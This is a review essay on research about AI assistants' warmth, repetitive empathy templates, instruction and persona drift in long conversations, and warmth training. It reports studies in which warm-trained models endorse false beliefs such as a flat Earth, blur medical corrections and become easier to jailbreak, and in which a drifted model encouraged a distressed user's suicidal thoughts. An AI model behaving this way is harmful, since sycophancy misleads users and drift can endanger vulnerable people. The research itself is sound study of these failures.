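Zhan and colleagues used the SENSE-7 participants' ratings to check whether people liked repetitive assistants less. In 69 emotional-support conversations, higher stickiness went with less willingness to use the assistant again. The rank correlation was −0.287 (Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 to 1; p = 0.017). They call this direct evidence that repetition has consequences beyond monotony.

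This result is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers tested two measures, stickiness and the number of new tactics per turn, against four ratings each, and this was the only significant result of the eight. If there were no real relationships and the tests were independent, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one p-value this low. A standard correction for eight tests would require a p-value below about 0.006. All four correlations with stickiness were negative, as one would expect if repetition annoys people, but each person gave all four ratings for the same conversation, so the ratings probably rise and fall together.

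A real correlation could also have other causes. The SENSE-7 assistant with the empathy prompt may have been more varied but better liked for other reasons. Repetition could also result from a conversation that is going badly, because a user who keeps explaining the same problem may get much the same reply each time.

### Why a template can please at first and grate later

Readers have good reasons to like the template at first. Restating the problem shows that the reply is about what they wrote, validation reassures them that their reaction isn't strange, and the advice gives them something to do. In Study 1, 500 people rated the replies for empathy without knowing who had written them. The three models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5, and the human writers' replies averaged 3.71.

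Each of those raters read only four to eight replies, written by a mix of people and models to different strangers, so few could have noticed one writer making the same moves in the same order every time. A regular user can notice this more easily, because they read dozens of replies from one source, all about their own life.

A regular user also learns less from the same sentence each time. The first "it makes sense that you're upset" can seem like a response to what the user said. Once the assistant has written it about both a late train and a funeral, the user knows it would have written that whatever they typed. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed had likewise learned to recognise the boilerplate in gentle refusals.

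Gueorguieva and colleagues write that the template's predictable cadence may not be apparent the first few times but "will become noticeable after multiple interactions". Neither they nor Zhan and colleagues tested this by following the same readers over time. A test would need to give people replies to their own problems over several weeks, some templated and others varied but equally good. It would then check whether ratings of the templated replies fell faster.

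The benefits of supportive replies might not fall with repetition. *Kind words do not become tired words*, a 2021 paper by Zhao and Epley that Gueorguieva and colleagues cite, argues that people undervalue the positive effect of frequent compliments. But someone complimented by a friend can usually assume that the friend noticed something, and praise after every message, whatever the message says, gives much less reason to think so.

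## Whether warmth declines as a conversation gets longer

Complaints about fading warmth can refer to three different faults, and the woman whose manager laughed at her draft might encounter any of them by her twelfth message. The assistant's wording may have cooled, from "of course you wanted to disappear" to "Here's the agenda". It may still be using the first phrase, but she has tired of it and no longer believes it, so the assistant seems cold to her. Or the assistant may have forgotten something she said at the start, such as that she couldn't face a meeting.

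To test whether the wording becomes cooler, researchers could take replies to messages in which the user expressed some feeling and have raters score their warmth. Raters would see early and late replies in shuffled order, each with only the message it answered. If they scored the late replies lower, that would mean the wording had cooled. If they scored both the same but the user, who had read them all in sequence, scored the late ones lower, the more likely cause would be that the user had tired of repetition. To test for forgetting, researchers could check something specific, such as whether the assistant still knows a detail the user gave or still follows its system prompt.

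Forgetting can make an assistant's wording less warm if the warmth came from an instruction that it no longer follows. But the two faults can also occur separately. For example, an assistant might ask kindly about a dog that the user has already said is dead.

### Ratings of empathy over a conversation

*The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) compared people's ratings of chatbots and human partners after text conversations. The paper doesn't report a decline in perceived empathy across turns, although other work has cited it for that finding.

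Online crowd workers read a news article, wrote a short essay about it and then discussed it for at least 15 turns with another worker or a chatbot. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, with instructions to act like a highly empathetic person and write no more than two sentences at a time. There were 96 conversations with chatbots and 59 between people. Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether their partner had "genuine empathy". Human partners averaged 5.42 and chatbots 4.04. The chatbots also scored lower on sharing the participant's emotions and, by a smaller margin, on seeing their point of view. Participants felt equally close to both kinds of partner.

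A single rating at the end of a conversation can't show whether warmth declined during it. Outside raters scored the empathy of every turn, but Liu and colleagues averaged those scores over each conversation. The chatbots averaged 2.74 out of 5 and the humans 2.36, which was not a reliable difference. Someone could still plot the scores by turn, but even a clear fall would be hard to interpret, because the outside raters' averages for the chatbots did not correlate with the ratings from the people who had talked to them (r = −0.01, compared with 0.43 for human partners).

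Comparing Wenger and colleagues' experiments with Liu and colleagues' study doesn't establish that warmth declines during a conversation. In the former, a single AI reply scored higher on empathy than a human one, whereas Liu and colleagues' chatbots scored lower than humans after 15 turns. But those chatbots were labelled "Bot", the question was whether their empathy was genuine, and the participants were discussing a news story rather than their own troubles. Any of these differences could have lowered the chatbots' scores.

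The most direct evidence on individual turns comes from simulated users. In *EmoHarbor*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 detailed user profiles and had it write each user's private thoughts as well as their messages. Another model, Qwen3-235B, then scored the conversations from that user's point of view. Each conversation could last up to 15 turns, but the simulated user could leave early.

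Ye and colleagues tested 20 models and described the turn-by-turn scores of one, ByteDance's Doubao-Pro. All ten of its scores, including empathy, fell slightly as conversations went on, except that the score for avoiding repetition fell markedly. Some of that drop is almost inevitable, because each new reply has more earlier replies it could repeat.

The real drop in empathy may be larger than the small one measured. Simulated users mostly left because the support wasn't helping, so the later averages probably come from conversations that were going better. Stronger models may decline less than Doubao-Pro, which was one of the weaker ones, averaging 2.81 out of 5 across all ten measures, compared with 3.77 for GPT-5 and 4.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When 50 real people rated their own conversations with five of the models, Qwen3-235B's scores correlated only moderately with theirs, at 0.41 for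 empathy and 0.44 for repetition. Those people rated whole conversations, so the comparison doesn't test whether the simulated trend is right.

This pattern fits repetition becoming tiresome better than it fits warmth fading, since the replies became much more repetitive but only slightly less empathetic. Real people reacted similarly in Hong, Choi and colleagues' *MATE* (2025), two experiments with 82 participants in which generic validation and a formulaic tone came across as hollow over several turns. Tactic stickiness compares each reply only with the one before, so it would not capture this build-up unless researchers tracked the measure through the conversation.

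### How an instruction loses its hold

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured instruction drift by having two copies of a model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy's prompt might be "Always reply in French." At each round, the researchers replaced its partner's latest message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a program checked whether the answer was in French. The conversation then continued from the original message, so the test couldn't affect later rounds.

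Over eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less, and began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%. The instructions came from a set of 100 covering things like language, answer format, facts to remember and the character to play. One told the model to respond "with lots of joy", which is fairly close to warmth, but the published averages combine all the kinds of instruction, so they don't show how well the models followed that one.

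Li and colleagues suspected that attention was involved. In a language model, attention is a calculation and is not directly related to attending to someone's feelings. The model writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time. Before choosing each one, it gives every earlier piece of the conversation a weight, which determines how much that piece contributes to the choice. The weights add up to 1, so if recent messages get a larger share, the system prompt gets a smaller one.

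A model performs this calculation many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. The researchers tracked the system prompt's share of attention in one head of LLaMA2-7B, a much smaller model, over 12 conversations. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the share of a 100-word prompt would have fallen gradually, to 10% at 1,000 words of text and 5% at 2,000. Instead, the share stayed roughly level while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply between turns. The researchers offer a mathematical explanation based on a simplified model, in which the language model's own words stay within the range of meanings set by the prompt, while the user's words widen that range.

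Compliance and attention both fell as conversations went on, but this doesn't establish that one caused the other. Li and colleagues say their observation shows "merely the co-occurrence" of the two. They also measured the two in models of different sizes. Other things change as a conversation grows, too. For example, the model has more of its partner's messages to imitate.

The researchers then made LLaMA2-chat-70B pay more attention to the system prompt by raising the prompt's share of attention to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2, and everything else shrinks to fit the remaining 0.8. The model followed its instructions better, but its score on a general knowledge test fell somewhat. This is good evidence that extra attention strengthens an instruction, but it doesn't show that a loss of attention had weakened it. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation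 also worked, and was more effective in later rounds.

### Newer models and longer conversations

Three later studies tested newer models, mostly in longer conversations. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested models told to play fictional characters such as HAL 9000. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) questioned models partway through long programming sessions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had models play students with ADHD describing their school day to a friend.

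| Study | Models | Length of conversation | What the researchers scored | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 | 8 rounds | Following an instruction, such as replying in French | Compliance fell in both |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Seven, including Gemini 2.5 Flash | Over 100 rounds | Likeness to the assigned character | Likeness fell, especially when users set tasks |
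| Ding and colleagues | 23 from ten organisations | 1,242 user turns in the main session | Keeping to an assistant's usual manner | 17 models lost at least 0.3 points out of 3 |
| Leins and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models | 28 turns | ADHD symptoms shown by the simulated student | Symptoms drifted from their initial level |

None of these studies measured warmth. Luz de Araujo and colleagues came closest by testing agreeableness, but their main results combine it with four other personality traits.

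Their results are still useful because they show the direction of the drift. As the characters faded, the models' answers became more like the ones they gave with no character assigned. This happened more when users asked for things like recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character. All the conversations fitted within the models' limits on text length, so the instruction to play the character hadn't been cut off.

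If warmth behaves the same way, an assistant with a warm system prompt would gradually return to its default manner, particularly once the conversation turned practical. The user would notice only if that default was much cooler. A model that is warm by default would change little, and one instructed to be curt might even become warmer.

In Ding and colleagues' study, models gave more personal answers as conversations got longer. A model asked about its favourite programming language might say in a fresh chat that it had no preferences, but after a long coding session it might name Python and explain why. Some users would find the second answer friendlier.

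The shift often appeared at the earliest point the researchers measured and then persisted, rather than building up gradually. Length alone can't explain it, because the researchers compared each session with meaningless filler of the same length. Unrelated coding sessions shifted the models' manner about as much as the original session did. Inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed a typical answer restored the usual manner in nearly every model they tried it on, so the models could evidently still produce it after hours of other work.

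Leins and colleagues compared ways of limiting drift. Repeating the student's full description reduced it by 35 to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27%. Repeating the instructions only when a monitor detected drift worked no better than repeating them on a fixed schedule. The most effective method, which reduced drift by 87%, used another model to write a correction identifying which symptoms the student was overplaying or underplaying. However, that model had access to scores from the same symptom checklist that the researchers used to measure drift, so the 87% figure probably overstates how well the method works.

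A general reminder to be warm could keep the assistant from forgetting but make its replies more repetitive. An assistant that receives "be warm and validating" every few turns may respond each time with "That's completely understandable." A note that the user has just mentioned crying would give it something specific to acknowledge. The effects of training may also last longer than those of prompting, as they did in one comparison involving expert adapters, which are small trained additions to a model.

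### Drift without an instruction

A model's manner can also change during a conversation without a system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran conversations of up to 15 turns between versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 and other models acting as users. They measured how far each model's internal activity moved from its usual pattern as an assistant towards the patterns it showed when playing characters such as a bard or a ghost. This activity moved little during coding and writing help, but much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

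The failures Lu and colleagues describe are dangerous, but they look more like over-attachment than coldness. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Other conversations ended with a model supporting a user's withdrawal from other people.

What the user had just said also mattered more than the number of turns. The content of the latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was. A conversation could therefore seem to drift steadily because the user was confiding more with each message, and an assistant could seem less warm as the user turned from feelings to plans.

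The other speaker's style can also have an effect. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Each model tended to settle into its own style, and some shifted their partners' style towards their own. Claude Haiku strongly influenced other models, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The studies by Li, Lu and Leins and their respective colleagues all used models as conversation partners, so some of the drift they measured may have come from the partner. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided this problem by preparing the users' messages in advance.

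*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) analysed 449 sessions with a voice assistant designed for older adults' care, and again the type of conversation mattered. The study tracked how often the assistant departed from its intended function, boundaries or process, and did not score warmth. In sessions about physical wellness, departures rose from 3% of the assistant's turns at the start to a peak of 38% about two thirds of the way through. In social sessions they never exceeded 11%. The peak may reflect what the assistant had to do at that stage of the session rather than steady forgetting of its instructions, which should have produced the worst results at the end.

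Some evidence counts against the idea that perceived warmth always fades with use. Participants' sense of closeness rose across the stages of an experiment by Hong and colleagues, and empathy ratings tended to rise over the six weeks of the exercise-coaching trial in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*. Neither result rules out cooler wording within a conversation, because people can grow fond of an assistant whose replies haven't changed, and the coaching took place in many short sessions.

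A general decline in warmth therefore looks unlikely. There is better evidence that models follow an added instruction less closely as a conversation gets longer, though the size of this decline varies with the model and the subject. It also seems to depend on how far the instruction takes the model from its default behaviour. Leins and colleagues left out default behaviour and mild ADHD symptoms because both show negligible drift.

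Suh and colleagues tested four assistants, only one of which had a prompt about empathy. If people using the other three also noticed empathy fading, the reason can't have been an empathy prompt losing its effect. Repetition is a more likely reason, because those three often responded in the same ways turn after turn.

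## Experiments in which assistants were made warmer

Several research teams have tried making assistants talk more like a friend, which might appeal to people who find them stiff and repetitive. The teams revised the assistants' replies, changed their instructions or trained them on friendlier examples. People often rated the results as warmer, but some found them insincere, and one kind of training made models get more facts wrong.

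### Less formal but too agreeable

Hong and colleagues based both MATE studies on 33 questions from an exercise that psychologists use to help strangers become close. Young Korean adults typed their answers in a chatroom, and GPT-4o answered the same questions as if it were another participant. The first 11 questions were light, such as whom they would invite to dinner. The next 11 covered subjects like friendship, family and their worst memory, and the last 11 included when they had last cried in front of someone. Each set took about 15 minutes and ended with a short questionnaire about how close participants felt to their partner.

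GPT-4o also had a persona. Before the conversation, participants rated 15 statements about their own character, values and interests from 1 to 7. A matched persona had the same ratings as the participant, and a mismatched one had the reverse, so a 6 for enjoying company became a 2. A neutral persona had a 4 for every statement.

In Study 1, 29 people received GPT-4o's ordinary replies. One participant described being depressed during the pandemic and struggling afterwards. GPT-4o remarked on their "range of experiences" and asked whether to move on to the next question. Another participant said nearly every reply ended with that question. Others said GPT-4o picked keywords out of their answers and offered sympathy that would have suited anyone. Participants still felt closer to GPT-4o after each stage, and people with a mismatched persona felt closer to it than those with a matched one.

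For Study 2, the researchers recruited 53 new participants and had GPT-4o revise each reply before sending it. They told it to leave out the subject of a sentence or say "you", to end sentences with a line break instead of a full stop, and not to ask for the participant's opinion. They also told it to offer advice or empathy only when the participant's concern fitted its persona. They did not tell it to make replies specific to what the participant had said, and not letting it ask for opinions removed one of the simplest ways of showing interest.

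| Measure | Study 1, ordinary replies | Study 2, revised replies |
|---|---|---|
| Formal markers, average | 1.32 | 0.00 |
| Informal markers, average | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| Agreement markers, matched persona | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Agreement markers, mismatched persona | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Found a matched persona too positive or agreeable | 1 of 13 | 10 of 16 |
| Closeness after the first stage, out of 7 | 2.26 | 2.87 |

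Formality almost vanished, according to the researchers' keyword count. But the count covered a few formal Korean verb endings and matched people's judgements of formality poorly (0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some formality may have survived in other forms. Still, several participants were surprised at how natural the conversation felt, and the group felt closer to GPT-4o after the first stage than people in Study 1 had.

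Then many of them tired of it. One called it "almost too inhumanly positive", and another compared it to Joy, the relentlessly cheerful character in the film *Inside Out*. The rise from one complaint in 13 to ten in 16 is hard to explain by chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.006), but it depends on how the researchers sorted the interview comments.

The complaint came mainly from people with matched personas. Hong and colleagues suggest that a persona resembling the participant shared more of their concerns, so the instruction to offer empathy applied more often. The number of agreeing phrases can't explain the pattern, because both groups averaged 0.20 in Study 2. Agreement markers doubled with matched personas and rose by only a quarter with mismatched ones because the matched group started lower.

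The keyword list may have missed the agreement that bothered them. Annotators who checked 200 replies found 51 agreement markers that the list had missed. The list also mixes agreement with validation, since its keywords include the Korean for "I agree", "me too" and "I understand". Perhaps the same "me too" sounds less sincere from a partner who already seems to share all of the user's tastes.

Many of the replies people disliked encouraged them rather than agreeing with something false. A student who said university was the hardest time of their life got a reply ending "I'm rooting for you—you've got this!" That line is friendlier than anything in the Study 1 example, and it could be sent unchanged to almost anyone having a bad year.

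By the third stage, closeness no longer differed reliably between the two studies. The estimated advantage of the revised replies had shrunk from 0.53 to 0.22 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.68, so a real advantage may have remained. The gap narrowed because closeness rose in both studies but rose more in Study 1.

Each study had its own participants, which may explain some of the differences. The revision also changed tone, punctuation, questions and empathy together, and Hong and colleagues don't attribute the results to any one instruction. The studies still show that a short test can mislead, because researchers who stopped after the first stage would have seen only the improvement.

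### Empathy that people did not notice

Extra warmth may also make little impression. In the coaching trial in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, participants chatted with GPT-4o on WhatsApp every two days for six weeks about becoming more active, and the version changed each week. One version was told not to be empathic, and a standard version kept GPT-4o's usual manner. A third looked for openings for empathy, such as self-criticism, then told GPT-4o how to respond, using strategies from a study of how health professionals answered similar messages.

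The researchers analysed 13 of the 33 people who started, mainly because many of the others dropped out. Many participants hadn't noticed the changes in empathy. One "did not really care about it being empathetic", since the point was to exercise more. Another did notice, and said the empathetic version seemed to be listening, which made its suggestions more persuasive. A third liked it in ordinary weeks but found its reflective questions overwhelming when she was very stressed.

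The three versions did not differ reliably in average step counts, in how useful people found the advice or in how firmly they intended to follow it. Intention and confidence changed slightly more favorably over time with the empathetic version than with the unempathetic one, by 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale, or less than half a point over six weeks. The p-values were 0.031 and 0.047, which is weak evidence because the researchers tested several outcomes. The paper describes a faster improvement, but in its analysis intention fell over time with the unempathetic version, so the empathetic version may only have slowed the fall.

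The paper also links empathy to fewer dropouts. Its percentages imply that nine people dropped out after last talking to the unempathetic version, six after the standard one and three after the empathetic one. If the version made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five.

We can learn little from this about people who write to an assistant because they are upset. The 106 people who filled in the recruitment survey tended to want a direct coach. Participants also complained that the sessions were repetitive and shallow, and that the chatbot kept treating an ankle injury as a problem after it had healed, so remembering the recovery might have helped them more than a kinder tone.

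### A supportive statement before the advice

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, came closer to testing the complaint about early advice. They asked 234 American adults to tell a chatbot about one habit they wanted to change and one situation that had caused difficult feelings. GPT-4o replied to each with a practical suggestion. For example, it advised someone overwhelmed by too many tasks to break them into smaller steps and use a priority list.

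Two groups of participants saw five seconds of "thinking" in a panel before the advice. In one group's panel, the thinking was supportive, and the chatbot said it aimed to give the overwhelmed person a place where their feelings "are validated and met with empathy". In the other's, the chatbot promised expert, evidence-based guidance. A third group saw no thinking. The same prompt produced the advice for everyone, and a separate prompt produced the thinking, so the panel did not show how the chatbot had reached its answer.

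People who saw the supportive thinking rated the chatbot's empathy at 55.6 out of 100, compared with 45.8 for those who saw no thinking. They also rated its warmth higher, at 4.71 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale. Some said the thinking made them more willing to listen to the suggestion. One person who saw no thinking said the advice was good but lacked "emotional weight", and that they probably wouldn't follow it.

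The expert version scored 52.2 for empathy, which was not reliably lower than the supportive version, so part of the benefit may come from showing any thinking, or from the wait. The supportive version scored higher than the expert version on emotional responsiveness, which covers things like sympathy and interest in the user, by 49.1 to 39.2, but 49.1 is only about halfway up the scale. The supportive thinking had no reliable effect on whether people felt respected or wanted to use the chatbot again.

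The supportive thinking also annoyed some people. A few called it fake, patronising or a waste of time, and others thought it excessive for a problem with a habit. One participant liked the advice but found it shallow because the thinking had led them to expect "a lot more empathetic and personalised answer". Stating an intention to be supportive is a weak form of validation, and the advice that followed was as brief and impersonal as before. Each conversation was a single exchange, so participants had no chance to tire of the supportive statements.

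### Training models to be warm

None of those experiments checked whether a warmer assistant still gave correct answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, using five models from 2024: Mistral Small, Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping their meaning. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they told it to write each message "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend", with reassurance, validation of feelings, informal language and frequent use of "we". They then fine-tuned (further trained) the five models on the rewritten replies. Raters judged the fine-tuned models'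 replies warmer than the original models' replies.

The original and warm models then answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the model and the test. The warm models' error rates were between 4.9 and 8.6 percentage points higher on all four tests. For some questions, the researchers also added a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, an attitude to the model or a mistaken belief.

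| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness, anger or happiness (average) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points. That is higher than the average for plain questions and presumably applies to particular models and conditions.

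In the paper's illustration, a user writes that they are feeling down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one replies that it's sorry they feel that way and adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" It could have expressed sympathy and still corrected them.

Most of the extra errors, though, came from a general loss of accuracy rather than from sycophancy. When users added neither a belief nor an emotion, the warm models already made 6.8 points more errors than the originals in this comparison, so only about four of the 11 extra points can come from the false belief.

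In one sample answer, the warm version of Qwen2.5 correctly said that Yves Saint Laurent was born in Algeria, but added a "fun fact" that his family had moved to France when he was six months old. He actually grew up in Oran. A single answer can't show that warmth caused the mistake, but a model that volunteers chatty details has more chances to get something wrong.

Other answers were vague where a plain "no" would have been clearer. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research (2026), most models will confirm that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one called it "an interesting response". A frightened person with chest pains needs the correction far more than a friendly tone.

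### Whether the warmth was to blame

Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested other explanations for the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama scored 8.6 points lower on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

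For comparison, the researchers also trained cold models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and the larger Llama on the same conversations with direct, emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested. This is good evidence that the warm replies, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the warm models' additional errors.

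The experiment doesn't identify which part of the warmth was responsible. The rewritten replies combined validation with reassurance, closeness and informality, and any of these might encourage a model to soften a correction. GPT-4o may also have lost some factual detail while rewriting, and the researchers checked only 50 of the warm replies. But according to the 2025 version, GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any detail lost in the first rewrite would therefore have been missing from the cold replies too, yet the models trained on those replies did well.

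The conversations deliberately mixed factual, creative, technical and other requests, and GPT-4o made them all warmer, so the models learned to be affectionate even when answering questions about code and trivia. When someone asked the warm version of Qwen2.5 for a diagnosis, it opened with "I totally get where you're coming from!" Many of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed didn't want this kind of warmth when they asked a factual question. A model trained to acknowledge feelings only when the user expresses them might lose less accuracy, but the experiment didn't include one.

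Ibrahim and colleagues also used a system prompt to ask three of the original models for the same kind of warmth. This reduced accuracy less than training did, and less consistently, although the drop reached 14 points for Qwen2.5 and 12 for Llama when users stated false beliefs. The researchers say that other ways of producing warmth may not have the same effects, and that companies may use more sophisticated training. They suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists.

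Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar experiment and found that training for warmth also made it easier for users to jailbreak models, or get around their safeguards. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no drop in how often their models refused harmful requests. Both results can be right if a warm model still refuses a plain harmful request but complies when a user tries to jailbreak it.

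Cheung and Yang then rewrote the users' side of the training conversations to make the users more disagreeable, and paired their messages with warm, calming replies. Training on these conversations made the models safer in three experiments on four models. A model that sees warmth only in friendly conversations may learn that being warm means going along with people, and conversations with difficult users give it examples of staying kind without giving in. The study was about safeguards, so it doesn't show that the same method would prevent factual errors.

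### Warmth as help and warmth as a risk

Some researchers and designers see warmth as part of good help. People who are upset may ignore sound advice if the assistant doesn't seem to have noticed how they feel. The participant who wanted "emotional weight" expected to react this way. The students in Feng's study rated advice higher when it came after support and inquiry. A kind reply can also keep someone talking long enough to reach better help.

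Others worry that warm language makes people trust an assistant more than they should. *Who Cares?* (Branch and Covaci, 2026) compares GPT-5.2's warm and neutral replies to the same messages. It doesn't report users' reactions, but its examples illustrate both views. When a sleepless user wrote that everyone would be better off without them, both replies directed them to emergency services and offered to help them write to someone they trusted. The warm reply also said "I can stay with you in this conversation". Branch and Covaci think this might encourage the person to keep seeking help, but also hints at lasting companionship that the system can't provide.

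In their other examples, the case for warmth is more doubtful. A person with dementia who asks whether the chatbot is their daughter may notice the affectionate tone and miss the correction. When a government chatbot says it is sorry about a rejected application, it appears to side with the applicant while speaking for the office that rejected them.

Ratings of empathy can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect people to like warm replies. Tests with checkable answers are more informative, and Ibrahim and colleagues' results clearly support those who worry about warmth when models are trained to sound like a close friend whatever the question. The experiment is weaker evidence against warmth in general, because prompting models to be warm did less damage than training them to be.

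In the visible-thinking experiment, however, Cox and colleagues raised perceived empathy without changing the prompt that produced the advice, so an assistant can seem kinder without becoming more willing to agree. Branch and Covaci's pair of crisis replies is consistent with this, since the warm version kept the same practical steps. But neither study tested whether the advice was correct, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a model that validated feelings while still correcting mistakes. None of these experiments varied validation and agreement separately, which would show whether a reply can have one without the other.

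### Loneliness and dependence

Researchers know less about whether warm replies make people dependent. A short conversation with a chatbot can reduce loneliness in the moment. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among 54 people who talked to an AI chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among 46 who talked to a person. Both drops were roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiment does not show whether the chatbot's warmth caused the drop.

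*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports the largest trial of longer use. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The trial varied whether participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether their conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither difference had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

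The trial is sometimes relevant to arguments about warmth because one voice was more engaging than the other, but it did not vary whether the replies acknowledged feelings. A chatbot with an engaging voice can still give advice before listening, and a text chatbot can validate everything a user says. The lack of an effect is therefore not evidence for or against validation.

People in the trial who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they used. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, found some support for both explanations. More use of social chatbots predicted greater emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. Feeling less socially connected,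 as measured more broadly, predicted more chatbot use later. The study did not vary the chatbots' warmth.

To test dependence properly, researchers would have to assign people to more or less validating assistants for weeks and measure how much each person came to rely on theirs. The coaching trial varied empathy for long enough to begin such a test, but its main analysis included only 13 people and it did not measure dependence. Its interviews suggest that attachment can help or inhibit users. One woman said that feeling there was "a real person on the other side" motivated her to be more active. Another participant had been afraid to give the chatbot negative feedback in case it got mad at him.

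## Whether automatic measures detect what users complain about

Developers can't ask millions of users to rate every reply, so they rely on automatic scores. Some, such as BERTScore, compare the wording or meaning of texts, but BERTScore didn't detect the repeated tactics that Zhan and colleagues found. Developers now often have a language model read and grade the conversation, a method called LLM-as-judge.

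The developer gives the model a definition of the quality to grade, a scale, usually a few examples that people have already scored, and finally the conversation. The model returns a score. To check replies to the woman whose manager laughed at her draft, a developer might define unsolicited advice, set a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal), and include one reply that people scored 1 and another they scored 5. Researchers then compare the model's scores with people's ratings of the same conversations. Those people may be experts, paid strangers or the users themselves, and a model's scores can match one group's ratings but not another's.

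### Predicting users' own ratings

Suh and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict how SENSE-7 participants had rated their own conversations. The prompt defined the seven dimensions and gave the five-point scale, but included no scored examples. GPT-4o reasoned step by step, gave a short explanation and then scored the whole conversation. The researchers compared its score with the average of the user's ratings of individual replies, and ran the test ten times.

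The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the conversations' ratings was 0.369. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, GPT-4o would pick the better-rated of two random conversations about five times in eight.

After rounding to whole levels, GPT-4o's scores matched users' ratings exactly 48.7% of the time and were within one level 96.0% of the time. Getting within one level was easy because users had rated 604 of the 672 conversations good or very good. The table compares GPT-4o with two methods that give every conversation the same score.

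| Method | Exactly right | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7% | 96.0% |
| Always answer "very good" | 46.7% | 89.9% |
| Always answer "good" | 43.2% | 97.0% |

GPT-4o got about 13 more conversations exactly right than the better of the two fixed answers, but always answering "good" beat it on the more lenient measure. A fixed answer can't rank conversations, though, so the correlation shows that GPT-4o had picked up something about what users liked. It also did slightly better when the researchers gave each of the five levels equal weight, correctly identifying an average of 28.6% of the conversations at each level, compared with 20% for a fixed answer.

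A model could score perfectly on this test and still miss many complaints. If a user rates nine replies 5 and one reply 1, the average is 4.6, which rounds to "very good". The label GPT-4o had to predict therefore doesn't show that the user complained about one of the replies. Suh and colleagues suggest that future work could predict ratings of individual replies and treat each dimension separately.

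### A metric that rewards warmth

Hong and colleagues tested an older measure on conversations from their second study, in which GPT-4o had revised its replies to sound less formal. The measure comes from EPITOME, a framework that Sharma and colleagues published in 2020, and scores each reply for emotional reactions (warmth or concern), interpretations (showing understanding of the person's experience) and explorations (asking about it).

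The researchers used the interviews to identify 20 participants who had found the empathy hollow, too positive or unconditional, and nine whose accounts suggested it had suited them. The median overall score was 0.303 in the dissatisfied group and 0.313 in the satisfied group. The groups did not differ significantly on the overall score or on any of the three separate scores (p ≥ 0.334).

A study with groups of 20 and nine has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is larger than about 1.1 standard deviations. The metric could therefore have picked up a moderate difference that this study was too small to confirm. The researchers also had to translate the conversations from Korean into English, which may have removed some of what made a reply sound insincere.

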